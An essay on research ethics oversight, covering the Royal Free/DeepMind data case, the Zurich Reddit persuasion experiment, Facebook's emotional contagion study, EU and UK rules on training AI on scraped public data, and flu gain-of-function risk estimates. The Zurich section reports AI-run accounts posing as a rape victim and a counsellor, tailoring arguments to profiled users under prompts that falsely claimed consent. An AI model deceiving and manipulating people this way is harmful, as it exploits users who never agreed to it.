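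The Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough, and it had not shown that DeepMind needed 1.6 million records to test an app. The law firm Allen & Overy wrote in a blog post, *UK ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, that the decision had "wide implications for the health care sector". The regulator did not fine the trust, but it required an undertaking to put the arrangement on a proper legal footing and to commission an outside audit. Doctors went on using the app, Streams. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of the app at that time was lawful.

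Andrew Prismall, a patient, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. English law allows one person to sue for many only if they all have the same interest in the claim. Because the records varied widely, his lawyers had to base the claim on what even the least affected patient could argue, and that patient might have had one trivial appointment or might have talked about it publicly. The High Court struck the claim out in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. A patient with a sensitive record could in principle have sued alone, but few people would risk the cost. In practice, then, patients whom no committee had protected beforehand could not get compensation through the courts.

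The Royal Free classified its own project, and that classification determined whether anyone else would review it. An honest hospital can get this wrong, because people building something to help patients naturally think of it as care. Ranieri and colleagues found that the Confidentiality Advisory Group does not tell applicants whether they need its support, so the trust could not have got a binding answer from the group by asking.

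### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there, although the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The accounts' false identities included a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

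For some comments, a second model guessed a member's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the commenting model tailored its argument to that person. The researchers' instructions to a model, included in their draft paper, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. According to the draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

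In April 2024 the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform participants or comply with the rules, and no one at the university stopped them.

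The committee had no power to make its advice binding. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval from an official ethics committee for research on diseases and on the human body, which does not include an experiment in online argument. The university explained that, outside that law, its faculty committees only make recommendations and researchers are responsible for their own projects. The forum's moderators also complained that the team had told the committee it would use arguments based on general values, then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

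The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after they had finished it. The moderators complained to the university and made the matter public in late April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

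The researchers had two serious arguments for experimenting without consent. People who know they are arguing with a machine behave differently, so asking could have spoiled the result, and hostile governments might already be doing the same thing secretly. But a committee would have had to ask whether there was another way to find out, and there was a fairly obvious one. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had studied persuasion using existing posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. The method also did more than compare arguments, since someone who had been raped might have confided in an account that claimed the same experience. The team says that a person checked each comment for harm before it was posted, but that person could not have predicted how learning that a machine had written it would affect a reader.

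### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread between people who never meet. For some, it hid a share of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those that contained negative words. Emotions did spread, but only slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

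None of the users knew they were part of Facebook's experiment. The paper cited the company's data use policy, which everyone accepts on joining, as informed consent. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. In any case, users reading a general clause about data would not expect the company to try to alter their mood.

Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the experiment. Under federal guidance, a university normally counts as "engaged" in research on people when its staff deal with the subjects or obtain identifiable information about them. Facebook had run the experiment and kept the data, and Hancock had seen only results, so the board concluded that he was not engaged. Facebook was outside the federal rules because it was a private company spending its own money. The board's reading was defensible,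 but according to the paper, all three authors designed the research. An academic could therefore help plan an experiment on 689,003 people without his university or any outside board having to consider whether it should happen.

The journal, the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, published an expression of concern that the data collection might not have been consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. In October 2014, Facebook introduced an internal review process that examined studies of sensitive subjects, such as emotion, more closely. Its reviewers work for the company, so the process would not meet a requirement of independence.

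The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment at the time. Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew whether happy or sad posts were better for them. She argued that an ethics board could lawfully have waived consent because the risk was small and advance warning would have ruined the test. I think she was probably right about the waiver. Even so, a board could have required Facebook to tell people afterwards. It could also have asked whether the sample included teenagers or whether a tiny average effect hid a larger one on people with depression, but no one was in a position to make these modest demands.

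### Which failures a better committee would have prevented

These cases are a skewed sample because they include only failures that outsiders found out about. Facebook's study and Foresight attracted criticism after the people responsible had publicised them, the Zurich team told the moderators what it had done, and a journalist obtained the Royal Free agreement. A consortium that gradually went beyond its approved uses without publicising it would not be on the list. The cases therefore don't show how common each failure is, but they do show what kind of repair each would need.

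| Failure | Clearest case | Would a better committee have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction | Facebook | No, because no committee had power over the company |
| Advice without force | Zurich | Probably not, because the committee saw the main problems and could not insist |
| Self-classification by the applicant | Royal Free | No, because the committee never received an application |
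| Purpose drift under a broad approval | Foresight | Probably, if an independent committee had seen each project |

The cases overlap a little. Foresight's consortium also classified its own work as COVID-19 research, and if the moderators are right, the Zurich team's change of method was a small case of drift.

In the Facebook case, only a change in the law would have helped, by making the duty of review depend on what is done to people rather than on who pays for it. Maryland has had such a law since 2002, and two law professors there argued that it covered this experiment. Because websites run thousands of tests a year, too many for a board to review each one, a legislature could limit the duty to experiments that try to change people's emotions or deceive them about whom they are dealing with. That would have covered both the Facebook and Zurich experiments.

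Advice can work well when it goes to someone who can refuse the applicant. England's Confidentiality Advisory Group only advises, but the official who receives its advice has no study to protect and almost always follows it. In Zurich, the advice went to the researchers themselves. A body that advises officials still has to check whether they act on its advice. In June 2026, NHS England's advisory group reviewed a sample of applications and found that officials had dealt clearly with most but not all of its comments. In one case, from Cardiff University, members had based their advice on information that appeared to be incorrect, and officials had not brought the application back to them, according to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026).

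The Royal Free's failure is a reason to have someone other than the applicant decide whether review is needed. A hospital that wanted to send identifiable records to a company could file a page describing the data, the patients and the purpose, and an official could rule within days. The mismatch between 1.6 million patients and one kidney app would be obvious even from that page. A binding answer would also help cautious researchers who now apply when they don't need to.

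A better committee would have made the most difference in the Foresight case, because the consortium's board belonged to the people whose projects it judged. NHS England could have kept the umbrella arrangement for speed, required an independent decision whenever a team proposed a new kind of method, and set the whole arrangement to expire once the emergency had passed. The June 2026 minutes show how independent review can work. Oxford researchers asked to enlarge a study that used AI on records of chest disease, and the group noticed that the paperwork was inconsistent about whether they were already developing an algorithm, which their existing agreement did not allow. The group told NHS England to find out urgently.

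Early review matters more for a trained model than for an ordinary study. Researchers can delete a table of results if a committee objects to it, but a model may retain traces of individual records that are hard to find or remove. A committee that first learns of the model from a press release therefore has few options besides blocking access to it.

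## Whether the model could govern AI training on public data

Developers train general-purpose AI models largely on text and images that they copy, or "scrape", from public web pages. These pages include arguments, diaries and medical disclosures by people who have never heard of the developer. No exemption committee considers whether a developer may do this.

### Who decides now

In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to train on public data. The federal exemption for public information lets a university team download ten million forum posts without asking a board to waive anyone's consent. A company spending its own money is usually outside the federal research rules, as Facebook was. State privacy laws generally exclude information that people have made public.

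European law protects personal data whether or not it is public. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who processes such data needs one of six legal bases, and consent is only one of them. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this basis applies to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three steps:

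1. It pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chat assistant can count.
2. It needs to process personal data to serve that interest, and no less intrusive method would do. If a model trained without personal data would work, the processing is unnecessary.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the developer's interest. Regulators consider what the data reveal, what could happen to people as a result, and whether they could reasonably have expected the use.

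These steps look much like the tests of purpose, practicability and risk that an exemption committee applies, but the developer applies them to its own project, and a regulator may check the result afterwards.

Regulators can fine a developer or even order it to erase a model, but a check made after training can still have little effect. The EDPB considered a developer that breaks the law during training and then makes its model anonymous, meaning that the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it is insignificant. In the EDPB's view, the GDPR would not apply to running that model, and the earlier breach should not make its use unlawful. A person whose posts the developer had taken unlawfully could then complain about the earlier breach, but not about the model.

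### Meta and the Cologne court

Regulators did review one large project in advance. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises it in Europe, that it wanted to train its model on what adult European users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It planned to start on 26 June, but postponed after regulators and a German consumer organisation objected. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for its opinion. Meta submitted a revised plan, and the regulator gathered comments from its counterparts and made recommendations. Meta then added a right to object and measures to remove identifiers. The regulator did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the measures worked. This history comes from the later court judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that brought the case.

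The Irish regulator did much of what the Confidentiality Advisory Group does. It questioned a plan before training began, obtained changes and set a date for review. But it never had to find that the use was justified, because the training could go ahead unless the regulator stopped it.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction on 12 May 2025, about two weeks before training was due to start. It argued that the matter was urgent because data is hard to remove from an AI model, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction after the summary examination used in urgent proceedings.

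*German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, summarises the court's reasoning. The court accepted that using anonymised data, or only users' conversations with Meta's assistant, would have produced an inferior product. It thought the extra harm was limited because the posts were already public. People who posted after 26 June 2024 could expect this use because Meta had announced it. The court could not establish that earlier posters had expected it when they posted, but they could still object or make those posts private. People who appeared in somebody else's post could do neither, and the court judged the interference with their rights fairly slight. It also gave weight to the EU's ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

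The court's finding on necessity is the weakest part of its decision. Meta had an account for every user whose posts it wanted, so it could have asked each of them for consent on screen. An English committee would have wanted to know why that was not reasonably practicable. The court considered whether less data would make a worse product, a test few developers would fail because more data usually makes a better one. Meta said it needed users' posts to teach the model regional customs, but posts from the people who agreed might have been enough, and nobody made Meta show otherwise.

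The GDPR prohibits processing some kinds of information, including information about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court thought users who posted such things about themselves had "manifestly made public" the information, which is one of the exceptions. For information about other people, the court assumed that the prohibition took effect only once the person concerned asked for removal. Under that assumption, if a man posts publicly about his sister's miscarriage, she has to find the post and ask for its removal before the prohibition protects her from its use in training. The judges were unsure enough about this to say they would refer it to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

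The ruling still allowed a full trial, but delay favours the developer here. In August 2025, eleven weeks after the same training was due to start, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a Dutch foundation's application to halt it because the court found the matter was not urgent.

### Changes in Brussels and London

The EU may soon write AI developers' legal basis for using personal data into statute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an omnibus package to amend the GDPR and other digital laws and cut businesses' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text would add an Article 88 bis, which would let developers process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen,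 2026). Many developers already rely on that basis, but its use for training has been legally disputed.

Campaigners call this a blanket permission, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), and the privacy group noyb calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). "Blanket" goes a little too far, because the proposed article refers to the existing legitimate-interest provision, which requires necessity and a balance of interests. The member states also want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the law would still cover most scraped posts. The campaigners are right that no outsider would have to approve training before it began.

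None of this is law yet. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the member states and the Commission. In October, the opposing groups in Parliament still disagreed widely.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator has worked by persuasion. On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office reported that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The regulator said developers must identify a lawful basis for training, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. It is monitoring the promises and preparing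 a statutory code of practice on AI. Since December 2024 it has also expected developers to show why other ways of collecting data would be unsuitable, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*.

Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepts nobody has a good way to remove a person's details from a model that has already learned from them. According to Jameson in *Mind the gap*, no legal condition for using sensitive data fits model training neatly.

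A single regulator obtained commitments that no individual user could have got from the ten companies. But these general commitments don't settle whether a company may take a particular collection of data. Someone who thinks a company should not have taken posts from a support group for rape survivors still has no published reasons to read and challenge.

### Whether "public" means "agreed to any use"

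Suppose that in 2012 Anna joined an online forum for people with bowel cancer. Under a nickname, she described living with a stoma bag and how her husband had reacted to it. Anyone could read the forum without an account. Many developers and some researchers would say she has no further claim because she made the information public.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a different view in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people expect information to flow in ways that suit the setting where they shared it, rather than dividing it into private and public. Five things define a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her drinking on the understanding that it will help with her treatment. If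 the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information and the subject are the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaches the norms of medicine.

Anna's post went to other patients and anyone else who happened to read it, on a forum where people share intimate details to help one another. When a company trains a model on the post, the recipient is a business and the terms are commercial. On Nissenbaum's account, Anna can reasonably object even though the page was public.

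Developers can reasonably reply that Anna chose to post openly when she could have joined a closed group or written to a friend, and so gave up control over who read her words and what they learned from them. A medical student could study the thread, and a novelist could borrow her account of the first week at home. If authors could choose the purposes for which people read them, a politician could publish a manifesto and forbid his critics to use it. Developers can add that a model trained on millions of posts mostly learns patterns, as a reader does, and keeps few of the posts word for word.

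Nissenbaum's account also risks favouring whatever people are used to. Few people would now ban search engines, though they changed how old forum posts spread. She anticipated this objection, and accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting, and wider values, better than the old one did. A model that could answer a frightened patient's questions at night might well meet that standard, but someone would still have to decide whether it does.

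The argument from choice shows that Anna accepted readers, including unkind ones. It is much weaker evidence that she accepted a use hardly anyone had imagined in 2012. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft whose consultation closed on 30 October, similarly says that people who put their data online have not thereby consented to scraping for a specific purpose. A website's failure to post a robots.txt file, the usual way of asking automated crawlers to stay out, does not count as its users' consent either. Whether people can reasonably expect scraping depends on the site. They can if the platform tells them that others may scrape their content, but not if it blocks crawlers and promises not to allow AI training.

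The argument from choice also fails for people who did not choose to post. Anna's husband never posted on the forum, but Anna described his reaction to her stoma there. People may also share public data with a limited audience in mind. In 2016 two Danish researchers released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and answers to intimate questions. One of them defended the release by saying that the data were already public, but many of those users had been writing for people who might want to date them.

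Publication therefore weakens some people's claims more than others'. A columnist who wants the widest possible audience has almost no privacy complaint about training, though she may have a copyright one. Anna has a modest complaint and her husband a stronger one. A committee could account for these differences by judging kinds of source, such as newspapers, open blogs and patient forums, since it could never judge each post.

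### An invented application

Suppose a company applied to a committee modelled on the Confidentiality Advisory Group for approval to train a general-purpose model on public posts that 300 million people wrote over 20 years, and then sell access to the model.

The committee would first ask about purpose, and the company would answer that the model will do many things. It might tutor children, summarise contracts or draft phishing emails. The EDPB recommends that a developer who has not settled on a use at least state the objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. That is sensible, but it gives a committee very little to enforce. A committee can object when a cancer study moves into heart disease, but almost any use of the model would fall within a purpose this broad.

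The company would easily pass the impracticability test. It has no addresses for 300 million people, many of whom posted under nicknames and some of whom are dead. The EDPB gives two examples about the related duty to inform people. A developer that scrapes a closed group of 5,000 named members, active in the past two years, should inform each of them. A developer that collects 20 years of posts by thousands or millions of people may put a notice on its own website and take other precautions. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that a developer owes people less individual attention when it takes data from more of them. A test of this kind would therefore screen out almost no application to train a large model.

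A committee could make the test stricter by applying it to each data source separately. A platform that trains on its own users' posts could ask for their consent when they log in. For other sources, the committee could ask how much worse the model would be without them, on a measure chosen beforehand. Developers can estimate this by comparing small models trained with and without a source. If removing patient forums made almost no difference, the developer would not need them.

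Risk is harder to judge. Suppose the company estimates a one in 100,000 chance, for each person, that someone will extract a damaging detail about them from the model. As with a leaked disease register, a tiny risk to each person adds up, here to about 3,000 people exposed. The details would also emerge one at a time, for as long as people use the model, so nobody would announce a breach or know whom to compensate.

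The committee would also have little reason to trust the estimate. Poireault reports the UK regulator's warning that researchers are increasingly able to show how people can extract training data, which may include email signatures and passwords. The EDPB's opinion notes that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can keep a copy and try new attacks on it for years.

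Some harms don't require extraction. A voice or writing style can help someone impersonate its owner. People may also write less freely if they expect companies to collect everything they say, which the EDPB calls a chilling effect. A board using the American criteria, which leave out long-range social effects, could approve the corpus without considering how widespread imitation affects the people who wrote the originals.

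The committee also could not rely on stopping the use later, since developers cannot yet easily delete personal data from a trained model, as the EDPB accepts. They can filter what the model produces, but Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a law firm's critique, argues that a filter leaves the data in the weights and only keeps them out of the output. It contrasts this with search engines, which can remove a result at one person's request and let that person check the removal. The critique is right that hiding data differs from removing them, but it is too quick to say that filters do not reduce the interference. Anna would be much better off if strangers could not get her story out of the model, though a filter would protect her less than deletion, because someone might get round it.

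Training day is therefore the effective deadline for an opt-out. Suppose that 20% of the 300 million people would object, and that the company's notice reaches 10% of those objectors before training. If every objector who sees the notice opts out, 6 million people leave and 54 million objectors stay in. The table shows how the result changes with the reach of the notice.

| People the notice reaches | Objectors who opt out | Objectors who stay in | Opt-out rate the company sees |
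|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 54 million | 2% |
| 50% | 30 million | 30 million | 10% |
| 90% | 54 million | 6 million | 18% |

The company could truthfully tell the committee that only 2% of people had opted out, but as with England's opt-outs, the rate is poor evidence of how many object. The committee could commission a survey asking people whether they had seen the notice and whether they would object, and refuse to let training start until the notice had reached some minimum share of people. The real figures would be worse than those in the table, because some objectors would never fill in a form, and each developer might have its own. The EDPB suggests opt-out lists that people can join before a developer collects anything. A single list for all developers would make opting out much easier, but it would have to hold people's usernames to match them to their posts, which would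 make the list itself sensitive.

A committee that copied the existing tests would therefore do badly. If it followed the English criteria closely, it would find consent impracticable and probably approve the training. If it required minimal risk, as American boards must, it could either refuse every large model or accept a guess about each person's risk.

### Three nearer models

The European Health Data Space offers a better pattern for the decision itself. Under the 2025 regulation, anyone who wants to reuse health records must apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The legislature has listed the permitted purposes, including training and testing algorithms for health care, and the forbidden ones, including advertising and decisions that raise a person's insurance premium. The body normally has three months to decide. It must publish its permits and refusals, and users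 must publish their results. Patients can opt out.

The permit holder works on the records inside a secure system and may take out only data that do not identify anyone. A developer who could not show that a model was anonymous would therefore have to leave it inside. A committee for web data could borrow the published refusals, the forbidden purposes and the rule that a developer must test a model before taking it out. The secure system would be harder to borrow, because anyone can copy the posts from the open web. The opt-out would also work less well, because forum posts are often written under nicknames and, unlike hospital records, can't easily be matched to a known person.

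Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review deals with harms that ordinary research boards leave out. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Applicants to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to state the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A multidisciplinary panel read the statements and could ask for changes, and researchers received no money until they had completed the process. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, and its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the lack of diverse voices in planning, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a follow-up study, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

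The researchers' views are encouraging, but they don't show whether anyone outside the university was safer. The timing is useful because the panel acts before researchers spend the money, when plans are easier to change. Governments that lend time on public supercomputers could impose a similar condition on model training. It would take a law to make a company that owns its computers wait for review, and a panel the company appointed itself would lack independence.

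Collective licensing deals with payment. A café that plays recorded music buys a licence from a collecting society rather than negotiating with each songwriter, and the society shares out the money among its members. In the Nordic countries, the law extends some of these licences to creators who never joined, if the society represents enough people in the field and outsiders can withdraw. Sweden's music society, Stim, began offering a licence for AI training in 2025.

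A licence of this sort has two advantages over a consent waiver. The society represents the people whose work the developer wants and can hold out for a better price, whereas a committee weighs their interests against the applicant's. People who never hear about the licence may also still be owed money, so they lose less by staying silent. People who post online rarely get either advantage. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, but the users had no part in setting the price.

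Payment would not solve Anna's problem, however. If a developer paid $60 million for the posts of 300 million people, each would get 20 cents, less than it would cost to send. A fund for patient charities might be a better use of the money. But Anna's objection is about her husband's embarrassment. Copyright belongs to whoever wrote a post, even if it reveals someone else's secret, so a licence to copy her words would not release the company from what it owes him.

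### Whether a committee would improve matters

The strongest reason to have a committee is that developers now judge their own cases. Under legitimate interest, a company weighs its own interests against those of the people whose data it uses, in a document that outsiders seldom see. A committee would have to explain its decisions, so if it allowed a developer to use patient forums, the people who run those forums could respond to its reasons.

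A committee could also attach conditions that individuals can't negotiate, such as excluding sites that bar scraping, removing names before training, and paying independent testers to try to extract personal details before release. The EDPB draft already lists some of these as things a developer should do or could offer, and a committee would check whether the developer had done them. Privacy World argues that the draft would in practice reward developers for documenting their diligence rather than for reducing the intrusion. A committee that only read documents would have the same weakness, so it would also need to see the extraction test results.

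A public register of sources would help even if the committee approved every application. Anna could search for the forum's name, and journalists could see which companies had used it. Developers object that source lists are trade secrets and would help anyone trying to plant false data. Those are reasons to withhold technical details, such as the weight given to each source, but not the fact that a company used a cancer forum.

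Critics would expect developers to gain influence over such a committee. Few people understand how developers build these datasets, and many of those who do work for the companies, used to, or hope to. The same few applicants would also return every few months. A legislature could fund the committee through a levy that does not depend on its decisions, bar members from taking jobs with applicants for some years, and reserve places for people from the communities that write the posts. These measures would reduce the danger without removing it. Still, a committee partly under developers' influence that publishes its reasons gives outsiders more to examine than an assessment that a company writes and keeps to itself.

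Delay is a reasonable worry, because developers train new models often and rivals abroad would not wait. But the present system isn't fast either. Meta's European training began about eleven months after the start date it first announced, while the Confidentiality Advisory Group's median research application took less than a month. That comparison favors committees, since a web corpus may draw on millions of sites and an English cancer study on a few datasets. Approving types of source would be faster than approving each training run. Once a committee set terms for public-domain books or open blogs, any developer could rely on them, and members could focus on new or sensitive sources.

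The global reach of the web is harder to deal with. The 300 million people live in perhaps 190 countries, and a British committee gets its mandate from a Parliament that a poster in Brazil did not elect. A developer could also train its model in a country with no committee and then sell it everywhere. Legislatures can address this by requiring approval before a model is sold in their market, much as the GDPR already applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. They can't fully make up for a committee's lack of mandate abroad. A national committee can decide what a developer may do to the people its legislature represents. Its conditions may incidentally protect others, because companies can't reliably tell where a poster using a nickname lives, but it has no authority to decide that the Brazilian's claim is outweighed.

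The most serious objection is that a committee would officially approve a practice that should require consent or payment. Writers, artists and forum members are still disputing whether companies may take their work. If a respected body approved the practice, developers could point to the approval and stop negotiating, and the decision letter would give only a brief mention to the 54 million people who objected without knowing it.

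Developers could reply that the law is already moving towards general permission. If the EU adopts Article 88 bis, training will have an express legal basis without prior committee review, and a committee with power to refuse would give people more protection than that. But this reply does not justify a committee that can only attach conditions, or one that decides cases where developers could have asked or paid. A legislature could exclude those cases by requiring platforms to ask their logged-in users and developers to buy licences where a society or publisher could sell them. The committee would then consider only what was left, mostly old, scattered or anonymous material whose authors nobody can find. It would have to be free to refuse the use of some of this material, such as the archive of a cancer forum.

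## Whether the model could govern dangerous-capability research

A developer who trains a model on old forum posts takes something from the people who wrote them. A laboratory that makes a flu virus more contagious instead exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, since an escaped virus could kill people on the other side of the world. Companies that test whether an AI system can break into computers also put outsiders at risk. Researchers have good reasons for this work, because it is hard to defend against an ability that nobody has studied.

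An exemption committee's usual tools are poorly suited to dangerous-capability research. The bowel cancer team could have written to the surviving patients in its study if it had paid the postage, and Anna can opt out of a database. But nobody can write to everyone a pandemic might reach, leave out those who object, or undo the harm afterwards.

### People outside the study

American research rules were written to protect the people researchers study. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal regulations mention only risks to subjects, and that some writers therefore doubt whether ethics boards should consider risks to anyone else. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, American standards set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on outsiders and don't require researchers to get their consent. In a challenge trial,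 for example, researchers deliberately infect a volunteer to test a vaccine. She reads a consent form and may leave the study whenever she likes, but a man she might infect on the bus home has neither protection. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that they matter equally.

An expert panel faced the problem when American officials asked whether researchers could infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that spreads by mosquito and by sex and can cause severe birth defects. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought such a trial could be justified in principle if it protected participants and bystanders. It advised against one at the time because the trial might not have brought a vaccine much sooner. Panel members Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Contentious risks demand a new approach* that existing oversight deals poorly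 with bystanders. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, they proposed that funding agencies keep a national list of reviewers and convene a special group for the hardest proposals. A substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves would be one reason to convene it.

Some ethicists would go further and ask bystanders for consent, according to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. That can work for a volunteer's partner, or perhaps for a village through its leaders. The alternative is to keep volunteers in a sealed ward until they are no longer infectious, which shifts the burden to people who consented. Neither approach helps with a virus that could spread worldwide.

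If everyone could veto every risk imposed on them, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a better test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003): exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly passes, because drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. Flu research is a harder case. A farmer in Laos bears at least as much of the risk of an escaped virus as a professor in Wisconsin, and probably more, since his hospital is worse. He may also be the last to receive any vaccine the research produces. Under Hansson's test, whoever approves the research would have to ask how it benefits the farmer.

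### The ferret experiments

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had passed H5N1 bird flu from ferret to ferret until it spread between them naturally. Virologists use ferrets because flu behaves in them much as it does in people. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) describes his announcement as the talk of the meeting. H5N1 had killed close to 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread readily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had similar findings with a hybrid of H5N1 and an ordinary flu virus. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, one grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. The researchers wanted to learn whether bird flu could start a human pandemic, and which mutations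 should worry people who monitor wild viruses.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, considered the work only after both teams had made the viruses and written up their results, so it could advise on what to publish but not on whether to make them. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The following March, after seeing revised manuscripts, it reversed that recommendation, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year.

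American universities did have committees that looked at such projects earlier. Since the 1970s, institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering have needed an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, including two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. These committees check whether the laboratory, training and protective equipment suit the organism. That is a sensible job, but it is different from deciding whether the rest of the world should bear the remaining risk, and most of the members work for the institution that wants the grant.

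### Two estimates from the same accident reports

In 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and published a rough calculation of the risk:

1. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections of workers in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.
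2. Models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people. If between 1% and 60% of those infected died, a pandemic in a population of 7 billion would kill roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion.
4. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives an expected toll of about 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

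The paper gives the range in the third step as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths gives an expected toll of 200, and the final figure of 2,000 requires a toll closer to 20 million. An expected toll is an average over many imagined years, in nearly all of which nobody dies.

Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons the estimate could be too high, such as better-than-standard laboratories and viruses that turn out milder in people. It could also be too low, since the 2,044 laboratory-years cover laboratories at other safety levels, and some countries that do this work have weaker standards.

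In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier began with the same American accident reports and argued that they have little bearing on his own facility in Rotterdam. Staff there handle viruses through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, work in pairs when handling animals, and have been vaccinated against H5N1. He started from a chance of infection below one in 70,000 per worker per year and reduced it for each safeguard. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) objected to nearly every step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

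| Step | Fouchier | Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year, as no reported infection involved a virus | No cases in 2,044 laboratory-years still allows a true rate of about 0.15% per laboratory-year |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Divide by 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | Multiply by 0.35 | Many of the workers in the accident data already had vaccines, so this counts them twice |
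| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Multiply by 0.2 | Also partly counted already, and useless if nobody notices the exposure |
| Infected worker sheds less virus | Divide by 100 | Five to eight is more realistic |
| Quarantine | Divide by 100 | No data support the number, and somebody has to notice the infection first |
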